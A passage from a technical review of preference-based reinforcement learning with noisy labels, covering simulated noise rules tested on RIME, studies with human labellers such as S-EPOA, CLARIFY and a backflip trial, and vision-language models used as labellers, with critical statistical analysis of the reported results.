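| 20% | 67 | 71 | 55 | 78 |
| 40% | 61 | 64 | 52 | 71 |

SARA's lead over the Preference Transformer is about one point when few labels are wrong and about ten points when many are. Rajaram and colleagues report that SARA's overall advantage over each baseline is statistically significant. Their test treats the 24 combinations of dataset and error rate as independent, although they come from only six datasets, so it understates the uncertainty.

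They also measured how closely each learned reward follows the programmed reward from step to step. On one walking dataset with 40% added errors, the correlation was 0.51 for SARA and −0.14 for the Preference Transformer. The Preference Transformer's policy nevertheless scored 94, compared with 108 for a policy trained on the programmed reward. A policy can evidently do well on this dataset even when its reward is slightly negatively correlated with the programmed one, so its score is weak evidence of the reward's quality.

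### Errors that depend on what the clips show

All these tests reverse labels without regard to the content of the clips. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, wrote rules that place the errors on particular pairs while keeping the overall error rate at 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%:

- *Distance noise* makes errors more likely when two segments have similar states and actions. A variant, called VAE noise after the variational autoencoder that it uses, measures similarity between compressed descriptions of the segments.
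- *Magnitude noise* places errors on pairs that differ in how much torque the robot applies. The idea is that violent movements look unstable and make the clips harder to judge.
- *Margin noise* reverses the labels of the pairs with the smallest predicted margins under the current reward model.
- *Hybrid noise* gives each pair a weighted sum of two scores, one for its predicted margin and one for distance, VAE distance or magnitude. It reverses the labels of the pairs with the highest totals.
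- *Adversarial noise* targets RIME's filter directly. It uses the true answers to find the pairs on which a wrong label would have the smallest loss, and reverses those.

The published formula for magnitude noise must be incomplete. Swapping the order of two clips would change the chance of an error from $N$ to $1-N$. If the clips were shown in random order, the formula would therefore reverse half of the labels on average, whatever the intended error rate.

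Li and colleagues ran RIME five times under each rule on the three locomotion tasks, with 1,000 labels for the Walker and Cheetah and 4,000 for the Quadruped. These are its average returns when 30% of labels were wrong:

| Noise | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Distance | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| VAE | 663 | 369 | 230 |
| Magnitude | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Margin | 498 | 182 | 195 |
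| Distance hybrid | 369 | 295 | 156 |
| VAE hybrid | 267 | 433 | 150 |
| Magnitude hybrid | 338 | 403 | 130 |
| Adversarial | 550 | 408 | 85 |

The damage is clearest on the Cheetah, where margin noise reduced the return from 473 to 182. The standard deviations between runs were 83 and 114, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. With 40% of labels wrong, the return was 309 under uniform noise, 2 under margin noise, and almost exactly zero under the distance hybrid.

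RIME's threshold helps explain why margin noise is hard to filter. A pair with a predicted margin near zero has a loss of about 0.69 whichever behaviour is labelled as better. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, the threshold ended above 0.69 on both tasks for which they give a value. A filter with such a threshold would keep wrong labels on these pairs and could not distinguish them from correct ones.

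Many other differences are too small to interpret with five runs. With 10% errors on the Cheetah, for example, uniform noise gave 652 and margin noise gave 550, but the margin-noise runs had a standard deviation of 222. On the Quadruped, uniform noise with 10% errors gave 575, with a standard deviation of 270.

Some rules were also easier for RIME than uniform noise. Across the four error rates, the eight other rules gave a lower average return than uniform noise in 30 of 32 cases on the Cheetah and 24 of 32 on the Quadruped, but in only 11 of 32 on the Walker. On the Walker with 40% errors, the return was 360 with distance noise and 120 with uniform noise. Li and colleagues suggest that a wrong label on a pair of similar clips does little harm because similar clips usually have similar returns.

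The Walker results need particular caution. With 1,000 labels and 30% uniform noise, RIME scored 363 in these experiments and 741 in those of Cheng and colleagues. The gap is probably too large to be due to chance, and its cause is unclear. If 741 is the better estimate, every other rule in the Walker column was harder for RIME than uniform noise.

Li and colleagues tried several weights for the magnitude hybrid's two scores and reported the one they call optimal for each task and error rate, apparently meaning the one that did the most damage. They used a fixed weight for the other hybrids, so part of the magnitude hybrid's apparent difficulty probably comes from this search.

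### Is filtering better than doing nothing?

Li and colleagues also ran PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, which have no filter, under uniform noise and every other rule except the adversarial one. They report that RIME was not the best of the four methods in 94% of cases on the Cheetah, 63% on the Walker and 56% on the Quadruped, and conclude that an explicit filter may not generalise to this kind of noise.

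If all four methods were equally good, each would fail to be the best 75% of the time, so only the Cheetah result among these percentages counts against RIME, and the other two favour it. The failure rates calculated from the paper's average returns are also lower than those stated in its text. Out of 32 combinations of noise and error rate per task, RIME did not have the highest average return in 26 on the Cheetah (81%), 16 on the Walker (50%) and 9 on the Quadruped (28%).

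Comparing RIME with PEBBLE alone shows the effect of RIME's additions more directly. Out of 32 cases per robot, PEBBLE had the higher average in 19 on the Cheetah, 11 on the Walker and 4 on the Quadruped. RIME's additions therefore usually helped on the Walker and Quadruped but slightly hurt on the Cheetah, where Cheng and colleagues had already found no advantage under uniform noise.

The Cheetah results with the distance hybrid are the strongest evidence against filtering. PEBBLE did somewhat better under this rule than under uniform noise at every error rate. With 40% of labels wrong, it scored 280 and RIME scored zero. The two methods received different wrong labels, because the rule depends on each method's own reward model, but PEBBLE's result shows that the rule alone does not make learning impossible.

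SURF handled noise worst in most of these tests. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on the Walker, it averaged 211 across error rates, compared with 692 for PEBBLE, plausibly because its pseudo-labels can multiply early errors. RUNE also scored lower than PEBBLE in these experiments, with 424 against 605 on the Cheetah. However, Li and colleagues found that RUNE performed about as well as PEBBLE under uniform noise on the Cheetah, and that it was more stable than the other methods across noise types.

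### When the experimenters know the error rule

These experiments can measure how much a known labelling rule affects a method's performance. On the button task with 40% wrong labels, RIME's average return was 68 under margin noise, 1,238 under uniform noise and 2,907 under magnitude noise. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a method will work. Success with 40% of labels reversed at random, as in the TREND experiments, doesn't show that a method can cope with a person who gets 40% of labels wrong.

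Knowing the rule also makes it possible to filter out likely errors. In one test on the Walker with similarity noise, Li and colleagues gave the program both the rule and the error rate, and trained it only on the pairs least likely to be mislabelled. This consistently outperformed RIME alone. When the program had the rule but not the error rate, keeping only the half of the pairs least likely to be mislabelled still helped at error rates of 30% and 40%. These gains show that a confidence weight can work well when it reflects how likely a label is to be wrong.

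Simulation can't show which pattern of errors people make. Margin and adversarial noise depend on the current reward model's predictions, which a human labeller never sees. People may make more errors on similar clips, or on clips with violent movements, but Li and colleagues assumed these patterns and left studies with human labellers to future work. Testing the assumption would require people's answers to comparisons whose correct answers are independently known.

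## Experiments with human labellers and physical robots

Most human studies in this field check people's answers against the benchmark's programmed reward, which is a fixed standard but not an independent source of correct answers. A person's answer can contradict it because they missed a difference that the reward measures or because they judged by a different criterion.

### How agreement changes with the return difference

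*S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) grouped pairs of clips by how much the two clips' returns differed under the programmed reward. Labellers watched clips of 50 steps, or 1.5 seconds, and chose the one in each pair that better met a written instruction. They judged 60 pairs at each return difference. Their answers matched the programmed reward less often as the difference shrank.

The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern. Uniform noise predicts the same share of errors at every difference, so the result is evidence against uniform noise as a description of people. The experiment is weaker evidence about the exact shape of the curve, because with 60 answers a measured share near one half has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. That is too wide to distinguish a logistic curve from other curves that fall towards one half.

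The labellers were the researchers, and their instructions closely followed the programmed rewards. For the running Walker, they had to prefer an upright robot to a fallen one, then the faster robot, then the one that travelled farther. The test therefore measures how well experts can apply a known reward to short videos. People who have to decide for themselves what good running looks like would probably disagree with the reward more often.

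Even a labeller who followed the instructions perfectly would sometimes contradict the reward, because the instructions rank the criteria while the reward combines them into one number. If one robot is barely upright and the other leans slightly too far but runs much faster, the labeller would choose the first, but the second may have the higher reward.

### Why uncertain pairs are often hard for people

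Many systems request labels for the pairs of clips on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most. Mu and colleagues show that this rule also tends to pick pairs of nearly equal quality. They assume that each model's estimate of a clip's return has a random error, with the same spread for every clip. The models then disagree most about which clip is better when the true returns are equal, because the logistic curve that converts a difference in returns into a preference probability is steepest at zero.

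Suppose three models predict margins in return of −1, 0 and 1 for one pair. Their probabilities are 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73, with a standard deviation of 0.19. For another pair they predict margins of 3, 4 and 5, which are equally spread, but the probabilities are 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99, with a standard deviation of only 0.02. The program therefore selects the first pair for labelling. In practice, it only tends to select pairs that are hard to judge, because reward models usually make larger errors on unfamiliar behaviour, which can lead it to select pairs that are new but easy to judge.

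The researchers simulated the problem with a labeller that answers at random when the trajectories behind two clips differ in return by less than a set fraction of the agent's recent average return. When the fraction was 30%, the labeller answered at random on 64% to 76% of the questions chosen by disagreement, depending on the task.

S-EPOA tries to avoid such questions by comparing different *skills*. Before any labelling, the agent learns a policy that takes an extra input $z$, and an exploration reward encourages it to behave differently for different values of $z$. Each value is one skill. Another network estimates the return $R(z)$ of each skill under the current reward model. The program then scores a pair of clips from skills $z_0$ and $z_1$ by

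$$\big(1 + |R(z_0) - R(z_1)|\big)\,\big(1 + \mathrm{Var}(P)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(P)$ is the ensemble's disagreement and the program rescales both quantities to lie between 0 and 1. A pair with the largest disagreement and no difference in skill scores 2. A pair halfway up both scales scores 2.25, so the program prefers it.

With the simulated labeller, the share of questions outside the random range rose from 24% to 46% on the running Walker and from 33% to 48% on the Cheetah, but by only two or three percentage points on two Quadruped tasks. The researchers also answered 20 questions in each of three runs per method, and their answers matched the programmed reward more often on S-EPOA's pairs than on pairs from three other methods.

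S-EPOA's policies also scored higher in most of the simulated tests, but probably in part because S-EPOA explored for 500,000 to a million steps before the first question, while PEBBLE explored for 9,000. In a test on the running Quadruped, this long exploration phase improved results even when the program chose its questions by disagreement.

### An embedding of what people can tell apart

S-EPOA needs an agent that can act during training. Some of the same researchers developed *CLARIFY* for fixed datasets (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It learns from the questions labellers skip as well as those they answer. *CLARIFY* trains a network that turns each segment into a vector $z$ of 16 numbers, called an *embedding*. The distance between two vectors should reflect how easily a labeller can choose between the segments.

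One part of the training loss uses only whether the labeller gave an answer:

$$L_{\text{amb}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{answered}}\lVert z_0 - z_1\rVert + \mathbb{E}_{\text{skipped}}\lVert z_0 - z_1\rVert.$$

Minimising this loss moves the two segments in a pair apart if the labeller answered the comparison, and closer together if the labeller skipped it. On its own, the loss overfits small datasets and can map many segments to the same point. It also doesn't use the information about which segment the labeller preferred.

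Another part of the loss takes two answered comparisons at a time. If $z^+$ beat $z^-$ in one comparison and $u^+$ beat $u^-$ in the other, it is

$$L_{\text{quad}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert z^+ - u^-\rVert + \lVert u^+ - z^-\rVert - \lVert z^+ - u^+\rVert - \lVert z^- - u^-\rVert\big].$$

This moves the two winners towards each other, the two losers towards each other, and each winner away from the other comparison's loser. It can be wrong for any single pair of comparisons, since the loser of a comparison between two good walks may be better than the winner of one between two falls. Over many comparisons the errors tend to cancel, because good segments win more often. When the researchers applied this loss to 1,000 points with random values between 0 and 1, it arranged them in a smooth progression from low to high.

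To choose questions, CLARIFY groups possible pairs by embedding distance and estimates from past answers what share of each group the labeller could judge. If the shares are 20% for close pairs, 50% for medium ones and 80% for distant ones, and the groups are equally common, about 2% of the pairs it draws are close, 10% are medium and 88% are distant. It then asks about the drawn pairs with the largest ensemble disagreement. A simpler rule that always took the pairs most likely to get an answer did worse, with a success rate of 61% at turning a dial, compared with 78% for CLARIFY. The researchers think the simpler rule's questions were too similar to one another.

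### CLARIFY's results with human answers

The main experiment with human labellers used recordings of the Walker walking, with 100 labels per run and three runs for each method. The comparison method, OPRL, chooses questions by ensemble disagreement alone.

| | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs the labellers could judge | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that matched the programmed reward | 87% | 67% |
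| Return of the trained policy | 421 | 266 |

At these rates, 100 questions produce about 55 matching and 8 contradicting answers with CLARIFY, and about 36 matching and 18 contradicting answers with OPRL. The difference in return is large compared with the standard deviations of 52 and 34, although three runs is a small sample.

Both policies still scored far below the 830 reached by a policy trained on the programmed reward with the same recordings. CLARIFY reached about 800 with 200 answers from a simulated labeller that skipped close pairs. The human experiment used half as many labels, and some of them contradicted the reward that the researchers used to score the policy. It isn't clear how much the smaller number of labels and the contradictions each lowered the result.

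Here too, the researchers did the labelling, using instructions that named the parts of the programmed reward. For the Walker, these were the "standing reward", then the "move reward", then the "upright reward". The 87% therefore shows that people familiar with the task can usually see which robot scores higher, but not what they would have preferred without these instructions.

In a separate test on three tasks, Mu and colleagues again varied the return difference. When the difference was larger, labellers skipped fewer pairs and their choices matched the reward more often, which agrees with the S-EPOA experiment.

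Avoiding pairs that people can't judge also means losing informative near-ties between quite different behaviours. Differences that labellers can't see are a more serious problem. If labellers skip comparisons between a robot arm that presses gently and one that presses dangerously hard, because the two look alike on video, the embedding places them close together. The program will then rarely select such pairs again, even if the labellers can later see a force reading.

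### Five students and a backflip

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME with people who did not know the reward. They recruited five students from unrelated subjects who knew nothing about robotics, and told them only that the goal was to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Each student's answers trained a separate pair of agents, one with RIME and one with PEBBLE. The program mixed the clips from both agents, so the students did not know which method they were labelling for. Each agent received 100 labels in batches of ten. The labelling took about five minutes, or about 20 including the wait for the agents to train.

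Nearly 40% of the answers contradicted the backflip reward that experts had written for the 2017 work. RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

This is hard to reconcile with RIME's results in simulation, where randomly reversing 30% of the labels already hurt performance. With 40% reversed, RIME scored only 498 on the Walker, although it had 1,000 labels, ten times as many as each student's agent received.

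A calculation shows how little information 100 such labels would contain. If each label flips independently with probability $e$, it can convey at most

$$1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits about the reward. This is 0.029 bits at $e = 0.4$, so 100 labels convey at most 2.9 bits. That is enough to choose between seven or eight equally likely options. It might tell the agent to rotate backwards instead of forwards, but it leaves little for learning how to jump, rotate and land.

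### Explanations for the students' success

The students' errors may have been concentrated on near-ties. Early in training the robot mostly falls over, so many pairs show two failures that neither a student nor an expert could rank with confidence. If a student answered 80 such pairs out of 100 at random and the other 20 correctly, 40% of the answers would still contradict the reward. But the 20 clear comparisons could convey up to 20 bits, about seven times the limit if every answer had the same 40% chance of being wrong, and they concern the differences that matter most. In both return-difference experiments, labellers made more errors on close pairs, which supports this explanation.

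The simulated labeller in the S-EPOA experiments had the same pattern. When 64% to 76% of its answers are random, roughly 32% to 38% of all its answers are wrong. In one test at this setting, SURF scored 404 with 500 labels and 488 with 2,000, although it had been one of the methods most easily harmed by uniform noise. The tests used different tasks, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that even a high error rate is tolerable when most of the errors fall on close pairs.

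Alternatively, many of the contradictions behind the 40% figure may come from faults in the expert-written reward formula rather than labelling errors. It is only one attempt to describe a backflip, and the OpenAI staff who had written a reward for the task thought that human answers led to a more elegant backflip. If the students consistently preferred a higher jump or a cleaner landing, their answers could contradict the formula and still teach the agent a good backflip.

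Several backflips in a row were also easier to achieve than a high return on the Walker. The Walker score depends on posture and speed at every step, while the backflips count as a success even if they are clumsy. The agent had already learned to produce varied movements during RIME's exploration phase, so a fairly crude reward might have been enough to select the right ones.

RIME's filter and warm start probably contributed too, because PEBBLE did worse with the same students. But they can't be the whole explanation, since RIME also had both in the simulated tests with uniform noise.

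The published error rate is a single average, so it can't show which of these explanations is right. Plotting the contradictions against the difference in programmed return would help. If they disappear when the difference is large, near-ties are the likely cause. If students contradict the formula on pairs with very different programmed returns, and give the same answers when they see those pairs again, they are probably judging by another standard.

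### Labels that contradict the reward more often than not

Disagreement is even higher in two datasets of human comparisons of a simulated robot hand turning a pen, one of a set of tasks called Adroit. Yang and colleagues found that 60% of the labels in *pen-human* and 55% in *pen-cloned* contradicted the programmed reward. They describe the labels as exceptionally noisy.

Ordinary noise does not explain these figures well. A labeller who follows the programmed reward but makes independent mistakes less than half the time will, on average, contradict it in less than half of comparisons. Near-ties can't raise that average above one half, since a random answer is right as often as it is wrong. Such a labeller could produce the observed rates only through an unlucky sample.

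How much bad luck this explanation requires depends on the number of comparisons. Other human-labelled datasets of this type, such as those in Rajaram and colleagues' tests, contain between 100 and 500 comparisons. The table uses 100 and 500, and assumes an error rate of exactly one half, the most favourable case for this explanation.

| Comparisons | Chance that 60% or more contradict the reward | Chance that 55% or more do |
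|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8% | 18% |
| 500 | about 1 in 200,000 | 1.4% |

With 100 comparisons, labellers who were guessing could easily produce the 55% figure by chance. Chance is a much weaker explanation if the labellers did better than guessing, because at an error rate of 40%, the probability that at least 55 of 100 answers contradict the reward is only about 0.2%. These calculations treat the answers as independent. Chance could produce larger departures if many pairs share the same segments or one person gave most of the answers.

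If labellers consistently judge by a different standard from the reward, more than half of their answers could contradict it at any sample size. Suppose the reward gives one point for each step on which the pen is close to its target position. In clip A, the pen starts close to the target, stays there for 35 steps and then slips away. In clip B, it starts far away and is close to the target for the last 15 steps. Clip A scores 35 points and clip B scores 15. A person asked which hand is turning the pen well could reasonably choose B, just as the delivery-van players in Knox and colleagues' study tended to favour segments that improved the van's position. If a dataset contains many pairs like this, most of the answers will contradict the reward even if every labeller was careful.

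A mistake in handling the data is also possible. If a program read "first clip preferred" as "second clip preferred", correcting the error would change the rates to 40% and 45%, close to the rate among the backflip students. The published rates give no evidence of such a mistake, but anyone could test for it by watching a few pairs with large return differences and checking their labels.

### What the pen policies can tell us

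The trained policies may not settle whether the labels were good, although Yang and colleagues' method was competitive with an earlier one on both datasets when using these labels. An agent that had learned the reverse of the programmed reward would probably drop the pen or turn it the wrong way.

However, an offline policy can perform well without learning much from its labels. For this reason, Yang and colleagues avoided D4RL, the benchmark collection that includes the Adroit datasets, in their main tests. For the pen tasks, they also added a training term that encourages the policy to copy the recorded actions. The scores may therefore reflect the quality of the recordings more than that of the labels.

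Yang and colleagues conclude that the labels are the main limit on their method's performance in these tasks. As evidence, they report that every preference-based method got worse on the Quadruped as the share of randomly reversed labels approached 50%. This comparison is less convincing if the human answers were not random. Human labels that contradict a reward 60% of the time may contain a lot of information about a different objective, and a method that fits them well could score poorly on the benchmark because it has learned what the labellers wanted.

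A more useful test would be to train one policy on the human labels and another on the programmed reward, then ask new people which turns the pen better. This would help show whether the labels or the reward differed from the intended objective. The test would work best on a dataset with more varied recordings, because the two policies could then differ.

### From simulated clips to a physical robot

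The labellers in all of these experiments watched simulated robots. Two parts of the process take far fewer resources in simulation than they would with a physical robot.

At 50 steps per 1.5 seconds, S-EPOA's exploration phase of 500,000 to a million steps would take a physical robot about four to eight hours of continuous movement, before anyone had compared any behaviour. PEBBLE's 9,000 exploration steps would take four and a half minutes. These times exclude repairs and standing the robot up after each fall. Because the agent has no task at this stage, much of the movement would be useless or unsafe. CLARIFY needs no new movement to learn the reward, but it does need recordings of varied behaviour. Its Walker dataset contains 100,000 steps, or about 50 minutes of movement.

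The other is the labeller's waiting time. In the backflip trial, the students already spent about 15 of their 20 minutes waiting for the agents, although a simulator can run faster than real time. A physical robot is limited to real time, so asking for labels in ten separate batches would keep each person much longer. Fewer and larger batches would shorten the wait, but the program would have to select more of its questions without data on the robot's latest behaviour.

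A physical robot also makes it harder to measure how often a labeller's answers agree with the reward function. A simulator records the exact position and speed of every joint, so a program can compute the reward of any clip and count the labeller's answers that contradict it. With a physical robot, researchers would need sensors for every quantity in the reward, and errors in those sensors would look like errors by the labeller.

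## Experiments with vision-language models as labellers

In most recent experiments with people, each run used at most a few hundred answers. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, can supply thousands. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, collected 10,000 comparisons from the Gemini model in about ten hours, or about 3.6 seconds per answer. This is no faster than a person, but nobody has to watch the clips.

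### From an image pair to a reward

The usual procedure comes from *RL-VLM-F* (2024):

1. The agent acts, and the program saves a camera image at each step.
2. The program sends the model two of these images and a short description of the goal, such as opening a drawer. The model describes both images and compares how well each achieves the goal.
3. A second prompt contains the model's own description and asks for a label.
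4. The program fits a reward model to the labels with the Bradley-Terry formula, trains the policy on it, and returns to step 1.

The label can be "first image", "second image" or "no discernible difference". *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024), which applies the procedure to recorded data, leaves the "no difference" pairs out of the fit. *CoRe* (2026), which compares videos, does the same with pairs that the model labels incomparable. Dropping ties loses information if the two images really are equally good, but Luu and colleagues found that it often improved the policy, plausibly because a model also labels a pair as a tie when it has missed the difference.

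With one image per segment, the margin is the difference between two predicted rewards, so there is no credit-assignment problem. But a single image can't show movement, so a falling pole can look identical to one swinging back up. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) uses single images anyway, because vision-language models reason less reliably about several images or a video in complex scenes.

Luu and colleagues compromised on three frames per segment and trained policies with contrastive preference learning. The policies' success rate averaged 70% on four simulated robot-arm tasks, compared with 62% for RL-VLM-F and 52% for copying the recordings. With oracle labels in place of Gemini's, the average was 78%, so Gemini's labels provided about two thirds of the improvement over copying that oracle labels did. Using Gemini's labels instead of oracle labels did not lower the success rate at sliding a plate,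 but lowered it by almost 19 percentage points at sweeping a puck into a hole. Luu and colleagues also report outperforming their baselines on a physical robot arm, using 1,000 comparisons per task.

### Three model sizes on two tasks

Li and colleagues tested whether a model's labelling errors do as much damage as the same number of random errors. They used three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-VL, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and measured how often each model's labels contradicted the programmed reward. For comparison, they trained policies on labels reversed at random at the same rate. In CartPole the agent must keep a pole upright, and in Meta-World Soccer a robot arm must push a ball into a goal. Higher returns are better, which in CartPole means closer to zero.

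| Task and model | Wrong labels | Return with the model's labels | Return with equal uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7B | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32B | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72B | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer, 7B | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer, 32B | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72B | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

In the first row, the smallest model's labels were wrong almost as often as they were right, yet they trained a far better policy than uniform noise did. Li and colleagues explain that most of the model's errors were on similar images, where a wrong answer does little harm.

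The same explanation may apply to the backflip students, and the arithmetic supports it. If every label has a 45.8% chance of being wrong, the program needs roughly 140 times as many labels as it would without errors. If a labeller instead guesses on 92% of pairs, all of them near-ties, and answers the other 8% correctly, the error rate is nearly the same, but the program needs only about 12 times as many labels to get the same number of clear answers.

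The other rows are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues ran the two larger models with a single random seed. On CartPole, both did worse than uniform noise. Their few errors could have been systematic, or the result could be chance. In Soccer, uniform noise gave a return of 362 with 35.6% of labels wrong, but a return of only 3 with 29.6% wrong. Fewer random errors shouldn't make a policy that much worse, so single runs on this task evidently vary a lot. Li and colleagues also write that the smallest model led to faster learning than the larger ones, but its final return on CartPole was the lowest of the three.

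Training on labels from any of the models failed to solve Soccer, as did training on labels with uniform noise at the same rates. The task requires judging depth from an image, and the goal sometimes hides most of the ball. A person could also miss differences hidden in this way.

### A loss that follows the majority

One remedy for noisy labels is to replace the cross-entropy loss with the absolute error $|y - P|$. The slope of the absolute error with respect to the margin has size $P(1-P)$ whether or not the label agrees with the prediction. At a margin of 3, the slope of the cross-entropy has size 0.95 if the label contradicts the prediction and 0.05 if it agrees. The slope of the absolute error has size 0.045 in both cases, so a contradicting label has no more influence than an agreeing one.

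If a share $q$ of the labels for a pair favour segment 1, the average absolute error is

$$q(1-P) + (1-q)P.$$

For any $q$ above one half, this is lowest at $P = 1$. A flexible reward model therefore adopts the majority answer. Under uniform noise below 50%, it learns the same order as it would from clean labels. However, it treats a 55–45 split like a 95–5 split, so it loses information about the strength of preferences. If the labeller is wrong about a pair most of the time, minimising the loss makes the model fully confident in the wrong answer.

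In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) compared the two losses on four robot-arm tasks and found no benefit from absolute error. They suspect that their model's errors were not the kind that absolute error helps with. The model strongly favoured whichever image came second, but the program ordered the images at random, so this bias favoured neither behaviour on average.

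### Guidance that leaves the goal alone

Müller and Kudenko's main proposal is to give the labels less authority. They assume that the task already has a correct but sparse reward, such as 1 for each step on which the drawer is open and 0 otherwise. An agent exploring at random may never earn it. The model's comparisons supply hints about progress through potential shaping, the change of reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. The potential is

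$$\Phi(s) = 0.9\,\Lambda(\hat r(s)),$$

and zero where an episode ends. The agent receives the sparse reward plus $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$.

Suppose the starting position has a potential of 0.2 and the reward model wrongly gives hovering beside the drawer a potential of 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.99$, moving there adds about 0.3 to the reward, staying there subtracts 0.005 per step, and moving back subtracts about 0.3. The agent can't gain reward by waiting or going back and forth. If the program simply added 0.5 to the reward for each step of hovering, the agent would collect about 250 points in a 500-step episode without touching the drawer.

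Müller and Kudenko tested this with small models of 8 and 16 billion parameters, using five training runs per task. Shaping improved on the sparse reward in all five main tasks. When they added RL-VLM-F's reward directly, it helped about as much on two tasks but interfered with learning on the other three. In a separate test on door opening, with 20 runs per setting, they replaced the model with a program of known accuracy. Learning became clearly faster once 60% of labels were right. With every label wrong, the agent started more slowly but still learned to open the door, whereas a reward model fitted to the same labels and used alone would have trained it to keep the door shut.

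Shaping leaves the set of best policies unchanged but can change the speed of learning, and a real agent may stop improving before it reaches a best policy. Shaping also doesn't correct faults in the sparse reward, such as counting an object as grasped when the hand merely hides it from the camera. The method therefore suits tasks where success is easy to detect but hard to reach. It doesn't help when people turned to comparisons because they couldn't write down the goal.

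### Ratings and comparisons together

A vision-language model can also rate one segment at a time. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) fits a reward model to such ratings. Within each batch, it sets the boundaries between rating classes so that the reward model's class sizes match those of the vision-language model. If the vision-language model rates 60% of segments "bad", 30% "average" and 10% "good", the boundaries lie near the 60th and 90th percentiles of predicted return. Rating avoids any bias towards the second image, but it can't separate two segments in the same class. Katkuri and Kawada (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, instead ask for a ranking of a whole list.

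Vision-language models now supply several kinds of judgement besides comparisons. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 methods that use these models to judge robot behaviour. About two dozen use relative judgements, and some of those rank candidate actions without training a reward function. The remaining methods estimate success, progress towards completion or expected future return, or combine several judgements. In the review's tests, RoboReward, which grades behaviour from 1 to 5, was among the best at identifying completed runs. However, its grade stayed the same on about three quarters of the one-second steps in which the state of the task changed.

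In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected both scores and direct comparisons from GPT-5-mini and found that the two ranked about 20% of pairs in opposite orders. The comparisons agreed better with human judgements, so Wang and colleagues kept them and changed the scores as little as possible to match.

In the paper's example, the comparisons rank four items from worst to best, and their scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two scores contradict the ranking, so the program replaces both with their average, 2.5, and rounds up, giving 1, 3, 3 and 5. This removes the contradiction, but the middle two items now have the same score even though the comparisons ranked one above the other.

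They prove that if the comparisons rank the items correctly, this correction never increases the total squared distance between the scores and the true scores, before rounding. A wrong comparison can make the scores worse. If the model correctly scores two items 3 and 2 but its comparison ranks them in the wrong order, the correction changes both scores to 2.5.

Wang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on these corrected labels and tested it on 7,030 items with human annotations. Its overall score was 78.0, compared with 77.1 for the same model trained on uncorrected labels and 67.8 for RoboReward, so most of the gain over RoboReward did not depend on the correction. The clearest difference between the corrected and uncorrected versions was in consistency between scores and comparisons, which was 71.9% with the correction and 64.8% without it. However, the corrected version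 also had an extra stage of training, so this difference can't be attributed to the correction alone. Without that stage, its overall score was 76.6, slightly below that of the uncorrected version.

### Does the model know when it is wrong?

Filtering a model's labels by confidence only works if the low-confidence labels are wrong more often. The "no preference" option is the simplest form of stated confidence, but it can work poorly, as Müller and Kudenko's data show. They took 100 images per task and asked for a comparison of every pair in both orders. On drawer opening, 47.7% of the model's choices were correct, no better than chance, but it declared no preference in only 1% of comparisons. They suggest that rare use of this option could indicate good labels. Their figures don't consistently support this, since the model used for the kitchen tasks declared no preference more often on the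 microwave task than on the burner task, although its microwave labels were more accurate.

Liang and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested 27 evaluators on videos of real robots. None could report that the camera didn't show enough to judge. When the view contained no evidence about the task, most evaluators that compared pairs of images still reported progress. The review mentions methods that predict a distribution over progress or disregard uncertain matches, but nobody has tested whether their confidence falls when the camera misses the decisive event.

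The confidence threshold in Zhou, Chen and colleagues' *MARVL* (2026) filters rewards rather than comparisons. The method computes a reward at each step from the similarity between the camera image and a description of the current subtask. It sets a threshold $\theta$ at a chosen percentile of the similarity scores from the first 10,000 steps, then replaces each later score $x$ with $\Lambda(\kappa(x-\theta))$. With $\theta = 0.3$ and $\kappa = 20$, a score of 0.2 becomes 0.12 and a score of 0.4 becomes 0.88. This reduces the small scores that an agent could collect by doing nothing useful, but it also raises high scores that come from false matches.

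Probabilities computed from the model's output are somewhat more useful. TrustJudge, an earlier method that Wang and colleagues tested, averages over the answers a model might give, weighted by their probabilities. It raised the overall score of their finished model from 78.0 to 78.6, but it didn't resolve the contradictions in the training data, which still affected 20.5% of pairs. If a model reliably scores A above B but just as reliably prefers B in a direct comparison, averaging each kind of answer doesn't remove the contradiction.

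### Why asking again may not help

Repeated queries can average out random errors, but not an error that the model makes every time. Similarly, more viewers would not have helped with the robot hand that only appeared to hold an object. If a model always mislabels the same 30% of pairs, asking it five times about any of those pairs gives the same wrong label each time, so the majority label is also wrong.

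Swapping the order of two images can reveal more about a label's reliability than repeating the same question. In Müller and Kudenko's window-opening test, the model chose the second image 94% of the time. The published counts imply that it picked the same image in both orders for at most 13% of pairs, and that at least 90% of those consistent choices were correct. Keeping only the consistent choices would therefore leave far fewer labels, but they would be much more accurate.

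The same filter would have backfired on drawer opening, where the counts imply that at least 60% of the consistent choices were wrong. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the bright green drawer may look unlike anything in the model's training data. Whatever the cause, swapping the images removes the effect of their order but does not correct the misjudgement.

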